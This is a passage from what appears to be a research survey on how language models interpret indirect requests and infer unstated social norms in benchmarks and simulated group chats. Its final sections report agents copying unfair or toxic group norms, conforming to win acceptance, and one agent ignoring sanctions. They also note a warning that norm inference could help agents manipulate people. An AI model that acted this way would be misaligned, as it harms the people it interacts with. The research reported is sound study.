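Earlier tests relied less on context. *I'd rather just go to bed* (Louis, Roth and Radlinski, 2020) introduced Circa, a dataset of 34,268 indirect answers rather than requests. Crowd workers wrote yes/no questions for ten everyday situations, other workers answered them without saying "yes" or "no", and five people then judged what each answer meant. Versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, chose the correct meaning from four options 82–88% of the time. They still scored 78–82% when given only the answer, so the wording was usually enough to identify the meaning.

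*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on indirect requests, irony, metaphor and four other phenomena. In one story, a man called Nate is heading for the door when his wife points to the overfull garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose between four explanations, such as that she wants him to take the garbage out or that she wants to know his plans. The best models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's Flan-T5 XL, came close to human accuracy on some of the tasks. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the utterances, accuracy on indirect requests fell much less than accuracy on irony, for both people and models. Some requests, like "I am getting cold", were easy to recognise without a story.

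*Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024) presents IndirectRequests, a set of 453 utterances that leave out the detail the assistant needs. For example, "I usually watch Netflix on this device, can we play the song there?" means the television, not the kitchen speaker. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the utterances. Crowd workers then checked whether each one pointed to a single option, and estimated how likely a six-year-old would be to make the connection.

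A dialogue system based on T5, a small Google model, filled in the right detail for 51% of ordinary requests but only 13% of indirect ones. GPT-4 did much better on a related task, agreeing with crowd workers 84% of the time about which option an utterance implied. So even in 2024, indirect requests were mainly a problem for the small, cheap models that assistants ran on.

Someone also has to decide which reading is right, and in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) decided themselves. They wrote 120 Korean statements and gave each one a literal context and an indirect one. "It's nice outside" counts as information when a husband says it after his wife asks about the weather, and as a suggestion when she says it to him after he has spent the day on the couch. In another item, a restaurant employee tells a queue of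 customers "It's sold out", which the researchers count as a suggestion to eat elsewhere. All 52 people who took the test read it as information, so the researchers' answer is probably wrong.

The usual remedy is to collect several people's readings and keep only the items on which most of them agree. This makes the answers easier to defend, but it discards remarks that people find ambiguous. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) kept such remarks in *CEI*, where three trained annotators chose the speaker's emotion from a list of eight in 300 short scenes of sarcasm, strained politeness and the like. All three agreed on only 14% of the scenes. In one scene, a sibling who keeps skipping their turn to cook is going out with friends right before dinner, and the speaker says "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." One annotator chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy. The remark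 could well be both a reproach and a hint that the sibling should stay, but a test that requires agreement would leave it out.

### Three hundred questions in changing scenes

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, combined the fixed utterance with the agreement filter. They picked 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. They also listed 23 intents, including requesting, offering, scolding and apologising. For each question and intent, GPT-4o wrote scenes in which somebody might ask the question with that intent, and briefly stated what the speaker was implying. It could decline if no such scene was plausible, as with making a promise by asking "Have you done your homework?"

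Each test item consists of a question, a scene and five possible meanings. One of these is the literal meaning, and the others come from different scenes for the same question, so an answer that is wrong in this scene would be right in another. One item has the question "Don't you feel cold?", asked by a timid house guest whose host is sitting beside an open, drafty window. The options are:

- You should put on a jacket.
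- That was a cruel thing to do.
- Please close the window.
- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

Arai and Ren showed the items to 62 people and kept the 819 for which at least four of five readers chose the same meaning. They treated that meaning as the correct answer, even when GPT-4o had intended a different one.

When Arai and Ren had people write scenes for some of the same questions and intents, readers were more likely to infer the intended meaning from those scenes than from GPT-4o's. The model's scenes were also more unusual. To make "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" an insult, one person described a husband talking to his wife after a failed home-cooked meal, while GPT-4o described an adult child mocking a parent's messy dining area. Readers recovered the intended meaning nearly 90% of the time from GPT-4o's scenes for insults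 and rhetorical remarks, but less often from its scenes for requests and offers.

For the main comparison, Arai and Ren chose 400 difficult items and tested 12 models on them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the right meaning 67% of the time, while people averaged 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 64%, and GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 62% each. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored lowest, at 45%. Guessing would give 20%. The paper's introduction gives 76% for GPT-4o and 89% for people, which doesn't match the table of results.

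The 21-point gap between o3 and people probably overstates how often models misunderstand everyday questions. Arai and Ren picked the 400 items partly because models and annotators had disagreed about them, which was bound to lower the models' scores. On the hardest items, readers chose the meaning GPT-4o had intended only 27% of the time. On the full annotated set, GPT-4o scored 82%. The filter also raises the human score. If the right answer is whatever at least four of five annotators chose, the average annotator can hardly score below 80%. The items also cover all 23 intents, so none of these figures measures performance on requests alone.

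Arai and Ren describe two recurring errors in the model's answers but don't count them. One is attributing ill will to the speaker. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. The model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it took the sibling's confidence as condescension.

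The other error is to focus too much on one detail. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music now asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" Readers took this as a request to turn down the volume. The model had the same information but gave far too much weight to the sheepish expression, and interpreted the question as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music. A short list of patterns like the ones Briggs and Scheutz used would have caught the request, because it is a conventional indirect request with "please" in it.

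### Hints are harder than stock forms

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called READI. A model gets a generated picture of a scene and something one of the people in it says, then chooses what the speaker is trying to do from four options. The options include "literal traps" that fit only the surface meaning. The 102 items, 45 in English and 57 in Korean, fall into three levels of indirectness: conventional indirect requests, hints that mention something related to the request, and milder hints that don't.

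Gemini 3 scored highest, with 93% in English and 88% in Korean. GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%, and HyperCLOVA, a commercial Korean model, scored 78% and 79%. The table shows the average for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 at each level, and the average for five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (InternVL 3.5, LLaVA, Qwen3, A.X-4.0-VL-Light and KoLLaVA).

| Level | Example | Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, English | Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, Korean | Open models, English | Open models, Korean |
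|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | "Can you open the window?" | 93% | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 100% | 86% | 77% | 42% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 70% | 75% | 33% | 34% |

Each level has so few items that differences of a few points mean little, but both groups of models score much lower on mild hints in both languages. The open models' scores on mild hints are only slightly above the 25% they would get by guessing. The results include no human scores, so some of the mild hints may be hard for people too. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, the newest models in any of the tests described here, date from late 2025, so current models may well do better.

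The smaller models had more trouble with Korean hints than with English ones. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the errors to Korean food culture, differences between generations and expressive words that imitate sounds or movements. They also conclude that training on Korean makes a model more robust as requests become less direct. The evidence for this is weak among the commercial models. HyperCLOVA scored 76% on mild Korean hints, against 75% for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, but it scored 81% on strong hints, against their 86%. Local knowledge surely matters for some customs, though, such as Persian taarof, which calls for people to politely refuse things they want.

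Orsini and Brunato built INDIR-IT, an Italian dataset of 100 short stories. Sixty of them use 30 stock phrases, each appearing once in a context that favours its indirect meaning and once in a context that favours its literal meaning. Many of these phrases are requests. The other 40 stories use non-conventional indirect speech and cover more than requests. In one, Margherita can't find her phone, and Fausto tells her where it is by asking whether she heard it ring in the kitchen.

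The models and 21 Italian speakers rated each of four interpretations from 1 to 5 for plausibility, instead of picking one. Each cell of the table shows the average rating of the indirect meaning, then that of the literal meaning.

| Story | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, context favours indirect meaning | 4.6 / 2.6 | 4.9 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 2.3 | 4.9 / 3.8 |
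| Same phrase, context favours literal meaning | 3.6 / 3.6 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.5 / 3.1 | 4.3 / 4.5 |
| Non-conventional | 4.2 / 3.3 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 2.9 | 3.4 / 4.4 |

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, preferred the indirect meaning when a stock phrase signalled it and the literal meaning when there was no such phrase. GPT-4o rated the indirect meaning almost as highly without a stock phrase as with one.

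The human ratings also show that it is hard to get people to read a stock phrase literally. Even in contexts meant to favour the literal meaning, people rated the indirect meaning just as plausible on average, though this varied a lot between phrases. "Perché non...?" ("Why not...?") kept its indirect meaning in both contexts, with ratings of 4.9 and 4.6. For "Si può sapere...?" (roughly "May one know...?"), the rating fell from 4.7 to 1.0 when the context changed. A model that ignores context would therefore do fine with the first phrase but badly with the second, though both are common ways of speaking indirectly.

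One group of items in Koo and colleagues' Korean test uses statements as requests or suggestions, as in "It's cold in here". People gave the official answer to these items 72% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the 12 early-2024 models tested, scored 63%, GPT-4 38% and GPT-3.5 19%. But when a speaker pointed at the air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised a request.

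Koo and colleagues found that complaints and opinions were easier to recognise as requests than plain facts like "It's sold out". This fits Ruytenbeek's view that complaining is a familiar way of asking. It also suggests that "It's cold in here", the stock example of a hint in this literature, is one of the easier hints to recognise.

### Do models read too little into a remark, or too much?

Researchers have often described language models as too literal, and Arai and Ren call this a consistent finding of earlier tests. The evidence from older and smaller models is fairly strong. When the larger models that Hu and colleagues tested gave a wrong answer, it was usually the literal meaning.

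Most of the models in the Korean study scored higher than people on the literal items but far lower on the indirect ones. GPT-4 scored 85% on the literal items and 58% on the indirect ones, Mistral-medium scored 88% and 46%, and people scored 75% and 80%. These models seem to have done well on the literal items by treating most statements as literal. Claude 3 Opus was the exception, scoring 69% on the literal items and 75% on the indirect ones. Its main weakness relative to people was missing literal meanings.

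In DRInQ, models often chose a meaning that went beyond what readers thought the scene supported. The answer options explain some of this apparent reversal from Hu and colleagues' results. Hu and colleagues typically offered one sensible literal answer along with distractors that few readers would take seriously, such as that Nate's wife wants him to bring his friends over, so a model that missed the indirect meaning would probably choose the literal one. In DRInQ, when the right answer is an implied meaning, three of the four wrong answers are also implied meanings, so even a model that guessed at random would mostly appear to over-read.

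INDIR-IT avoids this problem because each interpretation gets its own rating. GPT-4o rated the indirect meaning higher than people did in all three kinds of story. Its ratings for the two irrelevant interpretations were almost the same as people's, so it wasn't simply giving higher ratings overall. Llama 3 8B had the opposite bias and rated the literal meaning at least 0.9 points higher than people did in every kind of story.

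Both descriptions seem right for different models, since small or old models tend to miss hints, while stronger ones tend to read too much into remarks. Most of the misses that Kim and colleagues describe in READI involve taking a hint as a plain description of the scene. This is consistent with the pattern, because five of the eight models they tested were small, and those models made most of the mistakes.

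An instruction to look for hidden meanings might help a small model on a cheap device, but it would encourage a stronger model to make mistakes like answering a request for less noise with an apology about music.

### What prompts and further training add

Arai and Ren tested instructions aimed at these errors. In one, they told the model to be charitable and not to assume bad intentions without evidence. In another, they told it not to draw conclusions from a detail unless the detail clearly matters to why the speaker is asking. In a third, they had it follow the steps of a cooperative listener, which are close to Searle's reconstruction: work out what the question means without any context, consider whether and how the scene changes that meaning, and then choose an answer.

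The step-by-step instruction helped most, though the larger models barely changed. On the full annotated set, it raised GPT-5 nano from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 mini from 71% to 81%, almost level with GPT-4o's 82%. GPT-5 nano's large gain is a little suspicious, because the model had scored 45% on the 400 difficult items alone and should do better on a set that includes easier ones. Its low starting score may partly reflect a problem with the basic prompt.

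Just asking models to explain before answering helped less. On the difficult items, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 56% to 62%, o3's stayed at 67%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 65% to 62%. Chun and colleagues found something similar with scenes of ambiguous emotion. Seven models averaged about 25%, compared with 54% agreement among people, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples improved the models' scores much. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help when the difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a tone of voice.

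Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gave GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash a short explanation of implicature in the prompt, then had them choose between an implied and a literal reading. The models were about as accurate as 20 people, who averaged 92%. Because every item came with the same explanation, the experiment can't show whether the explanation helped. The items covered sarcasm, "some" versus "all" and roundabout phrasing, but not requests.

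Further training can help or hurt, depending on its purpose. Hu and colleagues found that models with fewer than a billion parameters did no better than chance, but size alone did not determine performance. Flan-T5 XL did better than a version of Tk-Instruct, although both had 3 billion parameters and extra training to follow instructions.

In the Korean study, the open model Solar scored 65% at working out what speakers meant. Additional training took a version of it, T3Q-ko-solar, to the top of a Korean leaderboard but lowered this score to 60%. In READI, KoLLaVA, a Korean counterpart of LLaVA, did better than LLaVA in Korean (33% to 25%) but worse in English (29% to 51%). A small model fine-tuned for an assistant is therefore worth testing again on indirect requests, even if its other scores have gone up.

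### From choosing a meaning to giving a reply

A multiple-choice test gives the model a list of possible meanings. In a real conversation, the listener has to realise unaided that "Don't you feel cold?" might be a request to close the window, and this is a large part of understanding a hint. Arai and Ren accept that their format is only a proxy for testing whether a model responds appropriately.

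The options can also reveal the answer. In one READI item, a student asks to borrow someone's notes from yesterday's class "so I can catch up", and the right answer is that she wants to borrow the notes so that she can catch up, which is clear without the picture. Kim and colleagues tested how much the pictures mattered by shuffling them so that each utterance came with an unrelated scene. Gemini 3's score fell from 93% to 80% in English and from 88% to 81% in Korean, while GPT-5.2's fell from 82% to 73% in English and from 78% to 65% in Korean. They take the drop as proof that the test requires both words and pictures. It shows that the pictures help, but a model that still scores 80% with the wrong pictures is answering most of the items from the text.

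Multiple-choice tests can also underestimate how well a model understands a speaker. Koo and colleagues' options were names of speech acts, such as "suggesting" and "providing information", so a model could understand a remark and still choose the wrong label. When four of the models explained the speaker's meaning in their own words and people graded the answers, GPT-3.5's score rose from 50% to 79% and Claude 3 Opus's from 72% to 90%. (The abstract gives 65% for Claude 3 Opus on the written task, but the results section gives 90%.) The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the graders gave partial credit, but the written answers suggest that GPT-3.5 understood considerably more than half of what the Korean speakers meant.

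A model that can explain a remark may still not respond well to it. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared models as listeners, who judge whether a reply is appropriate, and as speakers, who have to produce one. They didn't test requests, but one of their tasks raises a similar problem. Someone who asks "How old is the current king of France?" assumes France has a king, and a good reply has to correct this instead of giving an age. On one set of German questions with false assumptions, the small open model Mistral-7B corrected the assumption only 2% of the time. Its judgements of other replies to such questions were also poor, but they were right in over 30% of cases.

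Most of the 14 models were better at judging language than producing it, but the gap was smaller for the strongest models and sometimes reversed. In a task about choosing between words like "the" and "a", as in "the sun" and "a sun", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word when completing a sentence, but were 14 and 18 percentage points less accurate, respectively, when judging sentences that already contained the right or wrong word.

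Success at judging language often didn't predict success at producing it, even on the same item. GPT-4o was consistent on one set of false assumptions, giving a good reply in 97% of the cases it judged correctly and 3% of those it misjudged. But in the task about "the" and "a", it correctly completed 64% of the sentences where its judgement was right and all of those where it was wrong.

Nearly all tests of indirect requests put the model in the listener's position. If a shivering guest asks, "Is it cold in here?", a model that picks "Please close the window" as the meaning from a list of five options might still reply that it feels fine.

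## Inferring a norm from conduct and reprimands

A newcomer usually has to work out a group's norms from what others do and what they object to. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country. The visitor notices a place to return trays at the far end of the room, but no sign telling anyone to use it. One diner walks over and returns a tray. Another leaves a tray on the table, and a stranger loudly scolds that diner.

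Most visitors would probably conclude that they should return their trays, even though only one of the two diners did. They could be wrong, since that diner may just like returning trays, and the stranger may be unusually fussy.

### Norms and desires as competing explanations

Tan and Ong propose that people treat a norm as a shared cause of everyone's behavior in a place, whereas each person has their own desires. A visitor can therefore combine evidence about the norm from several strangers without learning what each of them is like.

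They express this as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, along with the probability of each effect given its causes. For the tray, it has five yes-or-no variables:

- $N$: the norm exists.
- $D_1$: the diner wants to return the tray.
- $A_1$: the diner returns it.
- $D_2$: the onlooker wants the tray returned.
- $A_2$: the onlooker objects if the diner leaves it.

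Tan and Ong compare three versions of the network, which differ in how the norm influences behaviour:

- **Fully connected:** the norm changes what people want and also directly affects what they do. Some diners come to want to return their trays, and others return them reluctantly.
- **Joint effect:** the norm and people's desires both affect what they do, but the norm doesn't change the desires. This roughly matches Kant's distinction between duty and desire.
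- **Desire mediation:** the norm affects what people do only by changing what they want, in line with Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

### One tray and one reprimand

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose that if the norm exists, 80% of diners want to return their trays. Of these, 5% leave their tray anyway, as do 30% of the diners who don't want to return it. The probability that a diner leaves the tray is then

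$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.1$$

Suppose that without the norm only 40% of diners want to return their trays. Again, 5% of them leave the tray anyway, but now so do 80% of the others:

$$0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.5$$

These numbers fit the fully connected version, because the norm changes both how many diners are willing and how the unwilling ones behave. In the joint effect version, the norm would not change the share of willing diners. In the desire mediation version, it would not change how likely unwilling diners are to leave their trays.

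A visitor who starts out thinking that the norm is as likely as not then sees a diner leave a tray:

$$P(N \mid \text{tray left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17$$

Now the onlooker objects. Say that this would happen with probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.05 if it doesn't:

$$P(N \mid \text{tray left, reprimand}) = \frac{0.17 \times 0.5}{0.17 \times 0.5 + 0.83 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

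The reprimand outweighs the violation because a reprimand is ten times as likely with the norm as without it, while leaving a tray is only five times as likely without the norm as with it. If the onlooker had said nothing, the probability of the norm would have fallen only from 0.17 to about 0.10. About four diners would have to return their trays to raise the probability as much as this one reprimand does.

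The strength of the evidence also depends on who objects. If the visitor knows that the onlooker complains a lot, and would object with probability 0.3 even without a norm, the reprimand raises the probability of a norm only to 0.25. After a reprimand from one stranger, that probability is 0.67, and an objection from a second stranger would raise it to 0.95 if the two react independently. A second objection from the same stranger would add much less, because a fussy person is likely to object twice.

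### What people inferred

Tan and Ong tested their three versions on 200 people in the United States. Each person read one story about a tray in a restaurant and another about crumpled paper on a city street. In both, someone breaks a possible norm, and an onlooker either asks them to put it right or says nothing.

For each story, the researchers divided the participants at random into five groups. Four groups estimated the probabilities that the network needs, such as how likely the norm was to begin with, or how likely people are to return a tray when they don't want to. The fifth group, of about 50 people, judged how likely the norm and the desires were given what the characters did. They calibrated each version of the network on the first four groups' answers and compared its conclusions with the fifth group's. They also tested versions without norms or without desires. The table shows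 the correlations.

| Version | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

As in the tray example, people thought the norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after a reprimand.

It is less clear which version fits best. Participants judged that a norm changes what people want, which counts against the joint effect version. They also judged that a norm changes what people do even if their desires stay the same, which counts against desire mediation. Yet both versions predicted the tray judgements better than the fully connected one. The fully connected version best predicted the litter judgements and had a slightly higher average than joint effect, the next best (0.939 against 0.931). Tan and Ong favour the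 fully connected version, and suggest that people's intuitions about norms may vary too much for the tray results to be conclusive.

The tray story was a weak test because a network with no norm did as well on it as the fully connected version. Also, before anyone in the stories acted, many participants were already sure that the norms existed, so they were poor stand-ins for a visitor abroad. Tan and Ong recommend using a less familiar setting next time.

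### Learning many rules at once

The cafeteria visitor considers only one possible norm, but an agent that joins a community has to consider many. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this and put them in a simulated orchard. The agents earn reward by eating apples, but the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, so at least one of them has to clean it.

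A newcomer starts with 68 candidate norms. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the norms and follows them while pursuing their own interests. It updates its belief in each candidate norm $\nu$ separately:

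$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto P(a \mid h, s, \nu)\,P_t(\nu)$$

Here $a$ is what the other agents just did, $s$ is the state of the orchard, and $h$ is what happened before. To estimate how likely $a$ was, the newcomer works out what an agent bound by the norm would plan to do. If an agent passes up a neighbour's apples, a norm against taking them is a good explanation. This is much like plan recognition, except that the newcomer infers a shared rule instead of one agent's goal.

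The newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and within 300 steps it was confident of most of the norms. Earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error needed millions of steps. But the newcomer never became confident that farmers must pay their cleaners. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them, and the newcomer often mistook this difficulty for a sign that farmers had no duty to pay.

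The newcomer also inferred many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had learned 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of its inferred norms were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. No agent had ever moved under those conditions, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Other false norms nearly duplicated real ones but had a different threshold.

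In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a new agent had only one other agent to learn it from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, so they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through. Agents that started with no norms still converged on some, many of which served no purpose.

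No agent in these experiments reprimands another. Oldenburg and Tan point out that a sanction provides both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to follow it. They left sanctions out and instead made agents worse off when they broke a norm. Sanctions might have helped the newcomer drop some of its imaginary norms, since it could have seen agents break them without anyone objecting.

### Hidden norms in group chats

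Language models don't need a list of candidate norms written in logic, so researchers can test them in ordinary conversation. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts a model into a simulated group chat whose other members follow an unstated norm. For example, in a chat among students who have just received their exam results, members may respond to bad news with dark jokes, so a message of sympathy would be out of place.

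SCENE has 14 norms in seven opposing pairs. One group may use formal titles and another first names, so a model that always writes the same way will fit in with only one of them. The chats also vary in the occasion, the way the conversation draws the model in, and the type of sanction. In some, the model first sees another member break the norm and the others react. (Jacniacki and Bilski count 21,952 valid combinations, but the options they list allow at most 15,288.)

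Google's Gemini 3 Flash plays the three or four other members. They know the norm and react when the tested model breaks it, but they may not state it. The tested model can send a message, add an emoji reaction or stay silent. Each chat lasts up to eight turns, and Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 chats with each of six models.

The members have six ways to sanction a breach: openly calling it out, making an oblique remark, mockingly imitating the offender's wording, adding disapproving emoji, changing the subject, and ignoring the message. Gemini 3 Flash then labels the transcript, marking where members demonstrate the norm and where the tested model breaks it, as well as any sanctions and repairs. A repair is any move that backs down from the breach, such as apologising, retracting or changing register. The repair rate for an episode is

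$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{\text{sanctions followed by a repair within one to three turns}}{\text{all sanctions}}$$

The adaptation measure is about learning from examples. For each episode in which the model breaks the norm at least once, $X$ is the number of times other members demonstrated the norm before that first breach, and

$$Y = \frac{\text{later breaches}}{\text{all later actions by the model}}$$

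$Y$ is 0 if the model never breaks the norm again and 1 if everything it does afterwards breaks the norm. Jacniacki and Bilski then compare $X$ and $Y$ using Spearman's $\rho$, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means the model broke the norm less often in episodes where it had seen more examples.

| Model | Repair rate | Adaptation ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
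| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show clear signs of learning from examples. The correlations for the other four models are statistically indistinguishable from zero, although these models still repaired most of their breaches. In one episode, friends planning a trip kept their answers to one line, but Llama 3.3-70B continued to send long messages about the cabin and the board games despite four sanctions.

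The models' repair rate was highest after open callouts (80.4%) and lowest after mockery (61.4%). Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that the models were less likely to recognise an ironic message as criticism. This would fit the difficulty many models have with hints, since mockery also leaves the listener to infer what is wrong.

Some breaches came from the models' habits. The models complied 99.3% of the time in groups that used first names, but only 64.3% in groups that used formal address. All six models had this bias, with gaps of 27 to 44 percentage points. They also complied more often when the norm called for full answers (91.3%) than for short ones (81.7%). Developers can't count on an agent to pick up a norm of formal address from the chat.

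### Problems with SCENE's measurements

The group members are simulated, the chats are short and in English, and there are no human scores for comparison. The judge is also a Gemini model, so it could favour Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The scripted members kept to the script fairly well. They broke their own norm in only 2.1% of episodes and sanctioned the tested model in over 99% of the episodes where it broke the norm. But the type of sanction matched the assigned type in only 71.6% of those episodes. Jacniacki and Bilski attribute most of the mismatch to the judge's labelling. If they are right, the repair rates may also be unreliable, because they depend on the same judge.

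One sample episode shows the difficulty. Colleagues are fixing a software bug, and the hidden norm is to answer factual questions in one line. Claude Opus 4.7 gives a slightly long answer about the tests, and a colleague says she will run another set of tests. The judge labels her reply as a sanction, in the form of ignoring the model's message, and labels the model's next message, a compact explanation of the bug, as a repair. A human reader could easily see the exchange as ordinary work, with no sanction or repair.

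The repair rate also lacks a baseline. A model that breaks a norm once may well comply the next time even if no one sanctions it. The scripted members sanctioned nearly every offender, so there are too few unsanctioned breaches to show how often this happens. The differences between models and between types of sanction are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

The adaptation measure has a similar weakness. If a norm happens to suit a model, the model will tend to breach it late, after many demonstrations, and only rarely after that. This would produce a negative correlation even if the model learned nothing. Still, all six models faced the same scenarios and only two show the correlation, which is some evidence of learning.

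### Noticing that there is a norm

The same team removed the scripted reactions in a follow-up, *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026). They gave eight models 38 fixed group chats and asked for a single reply to each. Every chat contains two or three messages in which members follow a hidden norm, such as offering practical help instead of sympathy. Because the transcripts were fixed, all the models faced the same situations, whereas in a live chat the result also depends on how the scripted members happen to react.

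Without special instructions, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of the chats on average. When they were told in the prompt that there might be a repeated local pattern or norm, the average rose to 46.1%. Most of the gain came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 36.8% to 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5, which went from 47.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.5 barely improved, from 34.2% to 36.8%, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

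The two models that improved most seem to have had trouble mainly with inferring that the earlier messages should govern their own reply. Winiarek and colleagues again used a Gemini judge, but they also checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. The judge had been too strict in 12 of the 15 disagreements, so the scores may slightly understate the models' performance.

### Learning from other people's reprimands

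In the chats, a model may already know something about dark humour or formal address. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 50 arbitrary norms that a model could hardly have learned in training, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where a red X marks anyone who breaks the hidden norm. It must then complete a task in new situations without once breaking the norm.

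Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding 55.3% of the time, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.0%. The tasks were easy apart from inferring the norm. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded 90.7% of the time. The human score of 88% uses the best human result on each norm, so it shows that people can learn the norms from watching, but not that a typical person would beat the models.

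The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after seeing someone else's, and hardly at all after watching others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this belief while others made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. A learner that updated its beliefs as in the tray example would have dropped it much earlier. Human participants mostly reported learning from watching others, or from both watching others and making mistakes themselves.

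Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. Real groups would be harder to learn from in at least one way, because they rarely mark every offence immediately and in public.

Copying others can also be a mistake. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues had a newcomer join a discussion of difficult exam questions. The other agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response." Some of these agents also had personal quirks that nobody enforced.

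The models copied the quirks along with the norm, and some copied the quirks more often than the norm. Like Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer, they confused what people happen to do with what the group requires. When the researchers limited messages to 200 words and added long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, the models tended to follow the norm less often and give fewer correct answers. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

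Stronger models may be better at telling a norm from an unrelated habit. For the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, Li and colleagues gave the background agents an unrelated habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored 100% on six of the eight.

### Understanding a sanction and obeying it

An agent may recognise a sanction and still ignore it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept offending. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. Under Oldenburg and Tan's distinction between evidence and motive, the sanctions gave Anchor evidence of which conduct the society rejected but no motive to stop.

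### Picking up a group's bad norms

An agent that learns norms well can also learn bad ones. SCENE counts a dark joke about a friend's failed exam as a success if the group responds to bad news that way. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that better norm inference could make agents more likely to mirror toxic behaviour in groups that reward it. Better inference could also make agents harder to distinguish from human members and better at manipulating people.

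Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found evidence that agents adopt unfair conduct from their group. Chen sorted agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points. When the agents could keep points for themselves, group labels alone had a small effect. Most models favoured their own group much more after seeing its members favour one another. In all 15 OpenAI models tested, this favouritism nearly disappeared after a scripted history of equal treatment, and it reversed when the agent's own group had favoured the other group.

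Models may conform partly for social reasons. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that up to five of the six models tested conformed to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, not only because the group might be right.

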